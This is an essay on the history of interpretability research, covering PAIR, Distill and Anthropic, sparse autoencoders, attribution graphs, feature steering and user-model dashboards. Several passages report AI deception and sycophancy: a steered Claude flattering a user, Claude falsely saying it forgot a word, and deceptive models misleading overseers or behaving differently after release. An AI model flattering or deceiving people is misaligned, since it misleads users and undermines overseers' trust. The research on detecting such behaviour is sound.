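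Readers of the essay can move along the training curve and watch the weights change, much as they can in the TensorFlow Playground, which the essay recommends to beginners and Wattenberg also helped to create. The essay's scientific approach owes more to mechanistic interpretability researchers. Nanda, whom the credits thank, had already reverse-engineered a network that showed grokking.

Pearce and colleagues reported that grokking appeared only with suitable settings, and that one small network learned the general method first and then went back to memorizing. They hoped that studying simple networks would help explain larger ones, but said it wasn't yet clear how to apply these techniques to the largest models.

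### Patchscopes

A few months later, in *Patchscopes* (2024), Ghandeharioun, Caciularu, Pearce, Dixon and Geva proposed a way for language models to describe their own activations in words. All five worked at Google Research, and Mor Geva was also at Tel Aviv University. The code is on PAIR's website.

The method uses patching, but moves the activations into a completely different prompt. Suppose a researcher wants to know at which layer a model recognizes the name "Diana, Princess of Wales". The researcher runs the name through the model and saves the activations for the last word, "Wales", after a chosen layer. The researcher gives the model a second prompt, which lists three other subjects with a short description of each and ends with the letter "x". At the same layer, the researcher replaces the activations for "x" with the saved ones and lets the model continue. The model follows the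 pattern of the prompt and describes whatever the saved activations represent.

| Layer | What the model described |
|---|---|
| 1–2 | A country in the United Kingdom |
| 3 | A country in Europe |
| 4 | A title held by queens |
| 5 | The title of the Prince of Wales's wife |
| 6 | Diana, first wife of Prince Charles |

In the first layers, the activations represent only the country of Wales. Later layers gradually incorporate the earlier words, until the model identifies the person at layer 6. A probe would have been limited to answers that a researcher had listed in advance, whereas here the model could answer in any words.

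Ghandeharioun and colleagues compared Patchscopes with linear probes on 12 tasks, such as identifying a company's chief executive from the activations for the company's name. Patchscopes did significantly better on six tasks and worse on one, but the test conditions favored it. Patchscopes succeeded if the right answer appeared anywhere in a short passage after patching into any one of the model's layers, while a probe had to rank the right answer first and often had very few training examples.

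A fluent description can also contain information that wasn't in the activations, because the model continues to compute after the patch and may add facts it learned in training. The researchers acknowledged that the method therefore shows what the model can recover from the activations, but doesn't prove that all of that information was stored there. Someone who reads "first wife of Prince Charles", for example, can't tell which part came from the activations and which part the model added.

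Patchscopes turns activations into ordinary sentences, which take less technical knowledge to understand than any other form of explanation, but Ghandeharioun and colleagues did not test whether this helps people understand a model. Their stated aims also differed from PAIR's original agenda. They wrote that understanding a model's internal representations could help to "verify their alignment with human values", a goal that PAIR's founders had not mentioned when they announced the group in 2017.

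## Interpretability becomes the work of safety teams, 2021–2024

Some researchers who worked on Distill's circuits articles, including Chris Olah, moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, an AI company founded in 2021. By the end of that year, Anthropic's interpretability team had its own research website, the Transformer Circuits Thread, and had turned from image classifiers to language models. In an early report, the team defined its goal as "attempting to reverse engineer the detailed computations performed by Transformers", the type of neural network used in most language models.

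One early discovery was a circuit that continues repeated text. Suppose an article mentions Ada Lovelace and "Ada" appears again later. Some of the model's attention heads, the components that pass information between words, locate the earlier "Ada". Others attend to the word that followed it, and the model predicts "Lovelace". The team called these heads induction heads.

Anthropic justified the research on safety grounds. A model that behaves well during training might behave badly after release, and developers can't test every situation in advance. Researchers who understood a model's parts might be able to predict its behavior in new situations or monitor features connected with deception. The team later said it hoped interpretability could be a "test set for safety", but acknowledged that this would work only if explanations still held in situations unlike those in which researchers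 had developed them.

Doshi-Velez and Kim had made a similar case in 2017, but they wanted researchers to test explanations on people. Anthropic's team wanted an accurate account of the model, regardless of who might later use that account.

### More features than neurons

Neurons that respond to several unrelated things had already made circuits hard to read in image classifiers, and language models had them too. Anthropic's *Decomposing Language Models Into Understandable Components* describes a neuron in a small language model that was active for academic citations, English dialogue, web server requests and Korean text.

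The team's explanation was again superposition, with each feature represented by its own combination of neurons. For example, a network with only two neurons can hold three features, A, B and C, if their directions are evenly spaced around a circle:

A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87), C = (−0.5, −0.87)

A later layer reads a feature by multiplying each activation by the matching number in the feature's direction, adding the products, and replacing any negative total with zero.

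| Features present | Activations | Reading for A | Reading for B | Reading for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | (−0.5, 0.87) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The readings are perfect when one feature is present, too weak when two are present, and useless when all three are. Superposition therefore works best for features that are rarely active, such as most topics in ordinary text. Larger networks can also hold far more directions that hardly interfere with one another.

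Anthropic's team produced superposition in very small networks in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), and this work led the team to its best-known method. Martin Wattenberg, a founder of PAIR, co-wrote the paper, though the author list doesn't show which ideas were his.

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) report in *Towards Monosemanticity* that they spent a good deal of time on the obvious solution, training models that don't use superposition, and gave up. They explain why with a network that has one neuron, which is either on or off, and four equally common features, A to D, each followed by a different word. If the neuron detects only A, the network predicts the next word perfectly after A but has to guess among three words otherwise. Its average error, on the scale used to train language models, is ¾ × ln 3, or about 0.8. If the neuron is on for both A and B, the network always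 has to guess between two words, and its average error is ln 2, or about 0.7. Training would therefore favor the neuron with two meanings, even though this network has no superposition.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

The team then left the model as it was and trained a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to separate the features. Its first layer, the encoder, takes a list of activations, x, and calculates a strength for each of many possible features:

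fᵢ = max(0, weighted sum of the activations + constant)

Its second layer, the decoder, tries to rebuild the original activations by adding up the features' directions in those proportions:

x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

The directions d₁, d₂ and so on are the dictionary, and b is a constant. Nobody specifies what any direction should stand for. Training adjusts all of these numbers to make the following quantity as small as possible, on average:

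|x − x̂|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

The first term is the squared distance between the activations and the reconstruction. The second is the sparsity penalty, which grows with the total strength of the features. Each direction has length 1, because otherwise training could shrink the penalty by pairing tiny strengths with very long directions.

In the two-neuron network, the activations (1, 0) could represent A at a strength of 1, or A at 1.5 with B and C at 0.5 each, because equal amounts of all three cancel out. Both reconstructions are exact, but if λ is 0.1, the penalty is 0.1 for the first and 0.25 for the second, so training favors the simpler explanation. The penalty also makes sparse autoencoders tend to underestimate how strong a feature is. With A at 0.95 instead of 1, the squared distance is 0.0025 and the penalty is 0.095, for a total of 0.0975, which is lower than 0.1.

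Bricken's team preferred the autoencoder to more powerful mathematical methods for this problem, partly because it could handle billions of examples and partly because a stronger method might recover information that the model itself cannot use. Probes can also recover information that the model does not use.

The idea of using an autoencoder came from outside Anthropic. Bricken and colleagues credit Lee Sharkey and others with concentrating on it while the Anthropic team was still exploring several approaches. That work led to *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Huben, Cunningham and colleagues, 2024), and Cunningham later joined Anthropic's team. Language researchers had applied sparse autoencoders to word embeddings years earlier. Nothing in this history suggests that the method came from a human-centered group.

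Research by PAIR's founders did bear on whether sparse autoencoders could work. The method assumes that features are directions, and the Othello study that Viégas and Wattenberg co-wrote in 2022 seemed to show a network storing the board in some other way. Bricken and colleagues write that this put the idea "in jeopardy" until Nanda found that the network recorded "mine" and "yours" as directions. They single out the exchange as exciting. Their account is better evidence of influence than an ordinary citation because it explains how the result affected their confidence in the assumption behind their work.

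### Features in a one-layer model

Bricken's team tested the method on a one-layer language model with 512 neurons. They collected 8 billion lists of activations and trained dictionaries with 512 to 131,072 features, then closely studied one with 4,096 features.

One feature responded to Arabic script, which made up only 0.13% of the tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. Arabic accounted for 81% of the tokens that activated the feature and 98% of those that activated it strongly. The neuron with the most similar activity responded to a mixture of languages. When the researchers switched the feature off, the model got worse at predicting Arabic. A second model, trained from different random weights, had a feature that was active on nearly the same tokens, with a correlation of 0.91.

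The team chose these examples because they were easy to check, so it also tested randomly chosen features. Adam Jermyn, a co-author, scored 162 features and neurons without knowing which were which. Each score, out of 14, measured how confident, specific and consistent an explanation he could give. The median was 12 for features and 0 for neurons.

Jermyn looked at text from the whole range of each feature's activity. The team considered its earlier reliance on the strongest examples a weakness, since a neuron with several meanings can seem to have one if a person sees only those examples. Google's study of BERT had warned about a related illusion in 2021. Wattenberg, who co-wrote that study, gave Bricken's team detailed comments and so had a chance to influence its work, but the acknowledgments don't describe what he said.

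In another check, the researchers shuffled the model's weights and trained a new autoencoder on the shuffled model. Many of the new features responded to a single token, such as "file", and the researchers couldn't make much sense of the rest. Adebayo and colleagues had similarly used random weights to test saliency maps.

A trivial discovery about Base64, a code that represents computer data as letters, digits and a few symbols, may have been the most useful one for the argument about safety. The smallest dictionary had one feature for Base64, and the dictionary of 4,096 features had three. One of the three responded mostly to letters and another mostly to digits. The third puzzled the team until they noticed that it responded to Base64 that encoded ordinary text. An analyst using TCAV would have had to think of that distinction before testing for it.

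The dictionary was incomplete. When the team replaced the layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction, the model kept 79% of the improvement in prediction that the layer normally provided. The researchers also trusted no measure of success more than human judgment, and in the main test one colleague supplied that judgment.

### Features in Claude 3 Sonnet

A one-layer model has no practical use, and the team had worried that the method would fail on a large model. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied it to Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. They trained three dictionaries, of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, on activations from the middle of the model. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on each token, and together they accounted for at least 65% of the variation in the activations.

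Many features were abstract. One responded most strongly to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge and also responded to photographs of the bridge, although the team had trained the autoencoder only on text. Others responded to the same idea in several languages, or to both flawed code and general discussions of security flaws.

The researchers tested what features do by fixing them at chosen strengths while the model ran. In one test, a user claimed to have invented the saying "Stop and smell the roses". Claude normally replied that the saying was old, but when the team set a feature for flattering praise to five times its usual maximum, Claude called the user an unmatched genius. In another test, a user asked Claude to forget a word, and Claude falsely said that it had. When the team strengthened a feature related to inner conflict, Claude revealed the word and said it couldn't forget it.

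Templeton and colleagues warned against reading too much into features for lying or seizing power. A model needs some representation of lies to understand a novel, and having one doesn't mean it lies to its users. The interventions were also artificial, since the team usually had to push a feature beyond its normal range to get an interesting result.

Templeton and colleagues compared their features with directions that people define by example. They averaged the activations for one or two examples of a concept and subtracted the average for contrasting examples, much as users of the Embedding Projector define an axis. This simpler method worked in only two of seven cases where changing a feature had altered Claude's behavior as expected. The test was hard on the simpler method because the researchers had picked cases where their own method succeeded, and because they used far fewer examples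 than Kim's team, which had defined concepts for TCAV with dozens of pictures. They accepted that the simpler method might do as well or better with more examples. They saw the main advantage of a dictionary as finding concepts nobody had thought to specify, and cited the confusion over black and white discs in Othello as an example of what can go wrong when people choose the concepts.

The researchers did not think they had found nearly all of Claude's features. About 65% of the features in the largest dictionary were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens. Finding every real feature with current methods would take more computing power than training Claude did.

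### Two communities and four meanings of "mechanistic"

When Anthropic turned to language models, it entered a field that already had its own researchers. Saphra and Wiegreffe date close study of how neural networks handle language to about 2016. These researchers held their first dedicated workshop in 2018, and by 2020 the main conference on computational linguistics had a track for their work. They had already studied models through probes, attention patterns and individual neurons, and argued about whether any of these showed what caused a model's answers. Circuits research was new in the study of images, where saliency maps dominated, but Saphra and Wiegreffe regard its methods and goals in language as a direct continuation of existing work.

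Many of the newcomers came to interpretability from outside language research, or from outside machine learning altogether, because they believed that advanced AI might threaten humanity's survival and that understanding it could reduce the danger. They met on LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, websites where people discuss such risks. Some members of that community opposed publishing interpretability research at all because they feared it would help developers build more dangerous models.

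This community also provided money and training. From 2021, the MATS program became a major way into interpretability for people without a machine learning background. Charities linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, gave millions of dollars in grants. At some elite universities, student societies discussed AI risk and interpretability over free meals. Saphra and Wiegreffe think this support gave older researchers a reason to call their work mechanistic.

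They distinguish four meanings of the word:

| Meaning | Research that counts as mechanistic |
|---|---|
| Narrow technical | Finds the causal steps inside a network that lead from input to output |
| Broad technical | Describes anything inside a model, such as its weights or activations |
| Narrow cultural | Comes from the mechanistic interpretability community |
| Broad cultural | Belongs to AI interpretability, especially of language models |

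Google's study of grammar in BERT would count as mechanistic interpretability under the broad technical meaning but not the narrow one, because the researchers never altered the activations. The Othello experiments fit the narrow technical meaning better. The narrow cultural meaning doesn't depend on a study's methods. Nanda wrote in a popular guide that mechanistic interpretability "feels distinct" from other research, and pointed to its culture and taste.

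Once mechanistic researchers began publishing at academic conferences, language researchers complained that they were presenting old methods as new. Jacob Andreas joked on social media that it was the time of year "when we reinvent probing again". Yonatan Belinkov welcomed one paper as important but said it ignored about five years of relevant work. Mechanistic researchers replied that detailed accounts of mechanisms provided deeper insight, according to *Unboxing the Black Box*, which concludes that the dispute eventually led to a productive exchange.

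Saphra had published in the older community, so the history is partly a participant's account, although she and Wiegreffe discussed it with Nanda and Olah. Saphra and Wiegreffe cite the two BERT studies and the sanity checks on saliency maps, but they write little about human-centered groups and don't discuss PAIR as a group or human-computer interaction as a source of ideas. Their subject was a divide between two communities that study language models, so the omission is only weak evidence that designers were unimportant.

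### PAIR's changing place at Google

PAIR's visualization researchers had worked in Google Brain. In April 2023 Google announced that it was combining Google Brain with DeepMind, its other main AI laboratory, to form Google DeepMind. PAIR and its parent team, Responsible AI and Human-Centered Technology, were still in Google Research a month later, when Dixon and Terry wrote about PAIR's work.

Dixon and Terry's post shows how broad PAIR's work had become. Its researchers were studying how artists wrote prompts for image generators, helping designers prototype apps with language models, and training classifiers for abusive comments from as few as 80 examples. They also worked on interpretability, through the Learning Interpretability Tool and methods for tracing a model's behavior to its training data. When Dixon and Terry mention safety, they mean protecting people from harassment and toxic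 language. They don't discuss models that deceive their developers or escape control.

By September 2025, PAIR was at Google DeepMind. Tenney, who had led the paper on the Learning Interpretability Tool, described himself on his website as a scientist on PAIR, with a group working on the interpretability of large language models. His group asked why a model made a particular prediction, what knowledge its parameters contain, and how people can form their own mental models of how and when AI works. The last is a typical question for a human-centered group.

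Nanda led a separate team at Google DeepMind whose stated aims concerned safety, so the company had at least two groups studying the insides of language models. The groups overlapped somewhat. PAIR's Patchscopes paper had mentioned checking a model's alignment with human values, and Nanda had worked with Wattenberg on Othello. But Nanda had co-written papers at Anthropic before he joined Google, so he came from Olah's circle rather than from PAIR.

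### From Google and Distill to Anthropic

Shan Carter, who had a background in visualization, is the clearest link between design and Anthropic's interpretability team. He helped Google's visualization designers with the TensorFlow Playground, founded Distill with Olah and worked on circuits at OpenAI. By 2023 he was at Anthropic, where he "managed the overall team", according to the credits in Bricken's paper. He also supported work on the paper's interface for browsing features and helped draw its diagrams. Olah is credited with research guidance, so the credits don't show that Carter chose the questions the team studied.

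Few others from the Distill group appear in the later work. Of the six people who wrote *Zoom In*, only Olah and Carter also co-wrote Anthropic's papers on sparse autoencoders.

Adam Pearce seems to have moved to Anthropic directly from PAIR's circle. At Google, he co-wrote both BERT studies and Patchscopes and was the first author of PAIR's essay on memorization, published in August 2023. By May 2024, an Adam Pearce was among Anthropic's authors on the Claude 3 Sonnet paper. He built the display of related features, worked on the browser for exploring them, and helped develop the software that produced the published article. The papers don't include biographies, but the name and the specialty, interactive graphics, are the same. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) lists Pearce as a core contributor and Carter as an author.

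Pearce was not the only possible source for the 2024 paper's maps of features, though they look like earlier maps from Google, such as PAIR's map of word senses in BERT. Carter had already made similar maps for the 2023 paper, before Pearce's name appeared on Anthropic's work, and Distill's activation atlas had used the same layout program in 2019. Pearce's move shows that Anthropic employed someone with PAIR's skills, but it can't explain why the team chose sparse autoencoders, because the team made that decision first.

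Wattenberg's connection was different again, since he contributed to Anthropic's research without appearing in these papers as a member of its staff.

### New readers, publications and measures of success

Anthropic kept some of Distill's practices on its own website. The articles were interactive, and Bricken's team invited outside researchers to comment, citing Distill's discussion articles as inspiration. In a comment published with the paper, Nanda reported that he had repeated the main results on another small model. This gave readers an independent check, but Anthropic had chosen whom to invite, and no journal editor could reject the article.

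The team also published unfinished work. Anthropic's collections of developing ideas include early work that its researchers expect to publish more about and minor points that will probably never become a paper. *Circuits Updates* (2025) asks readers to treat these ideas like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting. Distill's editors had worked hard to make each article clear. The new format let other researchers see results sooner, but readers outside the field had to work harder to understand them.

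Commercial models made independent checks harder. Anthropic trained the one-layer model on public text so that others could reproduce the experiments. Claude 3 Sonnet was proprietary, and Anthropic withheld even its size for safety and competitive reasons. Outsiders could browse the published features but couldn't train their own autoencoders on the model. Bricken and colleagues had predicted that much of the remaining work would be difficult engineering of the kind large AI companies are good at, which is one reason the research became concentrated in those companies.

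The people meant to benefit also changed. Google's researchers had designed SMILY for pathologists and the What-If Tool for people who build models, and they watched such users work. Anthropic's immediate readers were other researchers, and any benefit to the public would come indirectly, through safer models. Anthropic's team judged a feature by whether it responded to one recognizable thing and changed the model's output accordingly. The team held a "Feature Party" where colleagues helped explore the dictionary, but neither of its main papers on sparse autoencoders tested whether the features helped anyone make a better decision about a model.

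Less is known about how the teams dealt with one another. Dixon and Terry don't mention mechanistic interpretability in their 2023 post, and Tenney's website doesn't mention Nanda's team. Neither source covers why PAIR moved to Google DeepMind, how it divided the work with the safety researchers there, or whether either group could influence the other's plans.

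## Interfaces for researchers, users and the public, 2023–2026

Anthropic researchers used sparse autoencoders to find millions of features, but a list of features doesn't explain how a model arrives at a particular answer. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) introduced the attribution graph, a diagram of the features that are active while a model processes one prompt. Arrows show how strongly each feature affects the others and the model's next word. Adam Pearce, who seems to have been associated with PAIR at Google, was a core contributor, and Wattenberg commented on an early version of the paper.

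### How an attribution graph works

A sparse autoencoder rebuilds the activations it receives, so it can't show how the model computed them. Ameisen's team trained a related network called a cross-layer transcoder. It receives the input to the part of each layer that processes words one at a time, and predicts that part's output using a small number of features. The researchers can then replace the original neurons with these features. With this replacement, an 18-layer research model predicted the same next word as the original on about half of a varied set of prompts.

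That is too inaccurate to explain a given answer. For each prompt, the researchers therefore add back whatever the replacement got wrong, as "error nodes" that nobody can interpret. They also fix the model's attention at the values it had on that prompt. The result reproduces the model's output exactly, and the effect of one feature on another becomes a simple product:

effect of A on B = activation of A × weight from A to B

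In Lindsey and colleagues' introductory example, Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller commercial models, completes the sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The model might first work out that Dallas is in Texas, or it might have memorized the answer from a similar sentence. With invented numbers, a feature that makes the model say "Austin" could receive these inputs:

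| Source | Activation | Weight | Effect on "say Austin" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | 4 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Say a capital | 3 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| Dallas | 5 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Error nodes | – | – | 0.3 |
| Total | | | 4.0 |

If the feature activates only when its total input exceeds 3, the model can't reach "Austin" without "Texas". The small direct effect of "Dallas" is a shortcut. The team found both a two-step path and a shortcut in the real graph.

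Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of arrows. A program removes the least influential features, typically about 90% of all features, and the smaller graph explains about a fifth less of the behavior. It often still has hundreds of features. Researchers explore it in an interactive display, where they can click on a feature to see text that activates it. They name each important feature and group features that play the same role. The team tried to automate the grouping, but no method covered every case.

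A graph describes the replacement model, so the researchers have to check it against Claude. When they suppressed the "Dallas" features, Claude named other state capitals. When they suppressed the "say a capital" features, it gave words that weren't capitals. They then replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features, taken from a similar sentence about Oakland, and Claude answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that Claude uses the intermediate step, since a memorized link from Dallas to Austin would not have produced that answer.

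### One prompt in four

Lindsey and colleagues, who built the method, have the rough impression that their graphs give "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they have tried. The published examples come from that quarter, and even these explain only a small part of what the model does.

Some failures come from holding the model's attention patterns fixed. In one case, Claude correctly answered a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended. The graph showed that Claude chose option B because a feature had marked B as correct, but not how Claude knew that. Four months later, *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) added an explanation of attention to the graphs. In another case, Claude refused a request for malicious software disguised with odd spelling and capital letters. The researchers couldn't trace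 why, because almost every node on the important words in the graph was an error node. That is discouraging for safety work, where unusual prompts matter most.

The names that people give to features can also be wrong. The team could check the names of arithmetic features by plotting when each one was active across all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. One feature meant that one number ended in 6 and the other in 9, but the researchers, going only by examples of text, had thought it meant "the sum ends in 5". They made numerous mistakes of this kind, and expected to do worse with vaguer subjects, such as the many features related to refusing a request.

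Ameisen and colleagues describe a basic challenge of interpretability as finding "abstractions and interfaces that manage the cognitive load", which could come from a paper on human-computer interaction. They measured how well the graphs reproduce and predict the model's behavior, scored the features partly with language models, and left readers to judge whether the groups of features made sense. Researchers in human-computer interaction would have evaluated the interface differently. Lindsey and colleagues say the display takes some time to learn, but they defend this approach by comparing their method to a microscope, whose value depends on what scientists discover with it. By that standard, the swap from Texas to California counts in the method's favor, whether or not anyone else finds the display easy to use.

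Other researchers can now make attribution graphs with *circuit-tracer*, a library that Anthropic released and that uses the same display as the original papers. Neuronpedia, a public website, lets people look up features and explore graphs of openly available models. It also hosts graphs that Anthropic had not analyzed, in the hope that visitors would find something new. A report on Neuronpedia describes replications and extensions by researchers from five organizations, including Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and comes with two videos called "Attribution Graphs for Dummies". Anyone can open the site, but its vocabulary and the need for a tutorial suggest that it mainly serves researchers and dedicated amateurs.

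### Golden Gate Claude

For about a day in May 2024, anyone with a Claude account could talk to a version of Claude 3 Sonnet in which Anthropic had turned up the Golden Gate Bridge feature. Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* gives examples of the model's replies. When asked how to spend $10, the model suggested driving across the bridge and paying the toll. It answered a request for a love story with one about a car that longed to cross the bridge on a foggy day, and it also imagined that it looked like the bridge.

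Willison (2024) called the model "absurdly fun and weird" in *Golden Gate Claude*, a post on a technology blog. When Willison asked for names for a pet pelican, the model's first suggestion was "Golden Gate".

The demonstration showed that changing one feature could affect Claude's answers on unrelated subjects, without any instruction in the prompt. It turned an abstract claim about the insides of a model into something people could try. But visitors had to trust Anthropic's explanation of how it worked, because a hidden instruction to keep mentioning the bridge could have produced similar replies. Anthropic also made the feature much stronger than normal, as in Templeton's experiments.

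The demonstration also did not show that turning up features is a good way to control a model. *The Eiffel Tower Llama* describes an attempt to do the same with a small open model and a different landmark. Steering with features worked less well than telling the model what to do, and adding more Eiffel Tower features hardly helped. The result might differ for a larger model with a better dictionary of features. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) calls the company's early experiments qualitative and treats them as the source of a hypothesis, which its researchers then tested on social bias.

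### The chatbot's model of its user

In 2023, Viégas and Wattenberg suggested that chatbots come with a simple dashboard for ordinary users, showing the network's internal model of the user (the "user model") and of itself (the "system model"). A chatbot's assumptions about a user are sometimes obvious, as when it uses a masculine or feminine form of "you", but more often they are hidden. For example, it might give worse answers to someone who seems less educated without that person finding out.

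Chen, Wu and colleagues built a version of the first half of this proposal, described in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024). Viégas and Wattenberg supervised the work at Harvard. The dashboard shows a chatbot's estimates of the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status, with a confidence percentage for each, and updates them during the conversation.

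The chatbot was Llama 2, an open model, so the team could read its activations. To train probes, the researchers needed conversations with users whose characteristics they knew, so they used language models to generate 13,900 conversations with simulated users, such as a teenager or a wealthy person. They added an unfinished sentence to the end of each conversation, such as "I think the age of this user is", and trained the probes on the activations for its last word.

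Users can also overrule the chatbot. If they set their gender to male, the program changes the activations while the chatbot writes its next answer:

new activations = old activations + 8 × (direction for "male")

The researchers tested this with 30 questions for each characteristic, such as how to style one's hair for a formal event. They generated two answers to each question, with the user model set to opposite values, and asked GPT-4 which answer suited which kind of user. Directions trained on the end of the user's own message worked better for changing the user model than the directions that were best for reading it.

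| | Age | Gender | Education | Socioeconomic status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of reading probes | 98% | 94% | 96% | 97% |
| Answers matched, reading directions | 90% | 80% | 87% | 93% |
| Answers matched, control directions | 100% | 93% | 100% | 97% |

Some changes were disturbing. When the researchers asked about travel to Hawaii, the chatbot at first suggested both direct and connecting flights. After they set the user's socioeconomic status to low, it said there were no direct flights.

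### Nineteen people try the dashboard

Chen and colleagues asked 19 people to get advice from the chatbot on an outfit, a trip and an exercise plan. Participants used the plain chatbot, the dashboard without controls, and the dashboard with controls. After six turns, the dashboard was right about their age, gender and education 78% of the time. Averaged over all turns, it was right more often for men (70%) than for women (59%). This difference may be partly because the probes were trained on conversations in which language models simulated the users, though the study had few participants.

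The dashboard can correctly show what the chatbot has inferred about a user even when the inference is wrong. One man kept getting suggestions for dresses, and the dashboard showed that the chatbot had classified him as a woman, which explained the bad advice. The 78% figure therefore measures the accuracy of the chatbot's inferences at least as much as the dashboard's accuracy in reading them.

Participants liked the dashboard and were more willing to use it again than the plain chatbot. They rated their wish to see the user model 6.1 out of 7. Five found it uncomfortable to see what the chatbot had inferred about them, and seven worried about privacy. One of them, comparing this with an invisible user model, said, "I'd rather see it and be able to adjust it."

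Nearly half of the participants also found biased behavior. One participant asked for a ten-day trip to the Maldives, then set his socioeconomic status to low, and the chatbot shortened the trip to eight days. Three participants got more detailed answers when they set their gender to male. Another participant, a woman who also found the answers better with that setting, was sad that "the settings to get a better answer didn't actually match my profile". Ten participants said their trust in the chatbot depended on whether its model of them was right. This is more sensible than trusting any system that comes with an explanation, as people in Microsoft's experiments often had.

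This suggests that participants learned something about the chatbot, including biases that the researchers had not expected. But the study had no questions with right answers, so it can't show how much their understanding improved or how many of their conclusions were correct. Participants might also have found the same biases by telling the plain chatbot that they were poor or male. Five did compare the controls with writing prompts, and preferred the controls because they were simpler. Most participants were students or researchers, and nine had doctorates.

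Chen and colleagues reply that they built the dashboard to start a discussion about design. They compare it to early car fuel gauges, whose needles swung wildly as the car moved, though drivers could still see whether any fuel was left. That defense is fair if the dashboard's errors are as obvious as a swinging needle, but a display of "female, 90%" gives users no sign that the reading may be wrong.

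The project also brought human-centered and safety research closer together. Its funders included the Open Philanthropy Project, which also pays for research on the risks of advanced AI, and an OpenAI program for safety research. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) cites the dashboard. The study uses probes and steering to detect and change deception and sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users whether or not they are right.

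### Chess concepts for grandmasters

AlphaZero, a program from DeepMind, learned chess only by playing against itself. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, found that it had nevertheless developed many of the concepts that human players use. Their co-authors included Kim, Wattenberg, Adam Pearce and the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik.

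In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), again including Kim, then looked for concepts that people don't have. TCAV requires examples of each concept, which nobody could supply here, so the team searched AlphaZero's activations for directions that represented new concepts and kept only those that seemed teachable.

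The researchers tried to teach these concepts to four grandmasters. The players first solved chess puzzles based on the concepts, then studied AlphaZero's moves in those positions, and then solved new puzzles. All four improved. Unlike the dashboard study, this experiment used problems with correct answers and tested people on positions they had not seen. With only four players, though, practice or luck could account for some of the improvement. Choosing better moves also doesn't show that the players learned how AlphaZero finds them.

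Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, studied another chess network that plays at grandmaster level. They could read human concepts, such as control of the center, from its early layers with up to 85% accuracy. In deeper layers, which contribute more to the network's strength, accuracy fell to between 50% and 65%. An interface that displays only familiar concepts may therefore omit much of what makes a system perform well, which is a further reason to look for machine concepts.

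### Models that explain themselves in conversation

The grandmasters couldn't ask AlphaZero questions. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* argues that language models make this possible. Its five authors at Google DeepMind include Kim, Nanda and John Hewitt, whose research on grammar had inspired the study of BERT by Google's visualization researchers. They want a model to act like a good teacher by working out what a person knows, offering help without being asked, and adjusting its explanations over several turns. Such teaching depends on the chatbot's hidden model of the user, which Chen's team had seen as a source of bias. Kim and her co-authors cite that team's dashboard paper as a warning that the hidden model can also affect a chatbot's behavior in unwanted ways.

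People need words to discuss a model's concepts, which may not match human ones. In earlier work, Hewitt, Kim and a colleague added new words to a language model's vocabulary, including one for "machine good", meaning whatever answer the model itself would rate as good. A person could use the word to ask for such an answer, or discuss the word's meaning with the model. A chess program could similarly name a concept that no human player has, then give a student puzzles on it that are slightly too hard to solve alone.

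Chen and colleagues built a dashboard partly because language models often give convincing but false accounts of their own reasoning. Kim and her co-authors agree that models have little insight into themselves, but suggest that a person and a model could investigate the model's behavior together. The person would ask what the model would do in various cases, and both would look for a pattern. This would replace introspection with something closer to an experiment, provided that the person checks what the model actually does.

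They also concede that a deceptive model could mislead the person it is supposed to teach, so methods that inspect the network directly may be better for high-stakes safety work. But they propose that researchers combine the two by questioning a model while altering its activations, much as surgeons talk to patients who are awake during brain surgery. Such a model would then have to keep its answers consistent with changes it did not control, though the paper does not show that this would expose a deceptive model.

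Conversations are hard to evaluate because each one goes differently and the user's replies affect the explanation. The paper's best suggestion is to test whether people can predict the model. After discussing "machine good" with it, for example, they could guess which new answers it would rate highly. The researchers would know the model's ratings and could check the guesses. They could use language models in place of people for quick, cheap trials, but they would still need human participants to find out whether people had learned anything.

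*Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare* (2026) compares explanations from a conversational assistant with an ordinary dashboard of charts. Ten people took part, but the researchers could use the results of only five. The assistant answers questions about standard explanations of a medical model, so even a large study of it would not settle whether a model can teach people about itself.

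### Whether users understand more

Later experiments tested displays of a chatbot's personality. In *Neural Transparency* (2025), people designed a chatbot by writing its instructions and saw a prediction, based on the model's activations, of how traits such as sycophancy would show up. Participants misjudged 11 of the 15 traits that the researchers could analyze. They liked the display and trusted the system more, but the display did not change their designs in the way the researchers had expected. The pathologists in Cai's study had likewise trusted a search tool more without any measurable improvement in their diagnoses.

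The best evidence of improved understanding comes from *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (2026), a randomized experiment with 246 people. Participants read a chatbot's instructions and predicted how it would behave, then talked to it for a limited time and judged how it had behaved. The researchers tested three conditions: a display of the model's activations that updated throughout the conversation, a fixed display, and no display. The updating display made people significantly better at both tasks and less overconfident in their ability to predict the chatbot.

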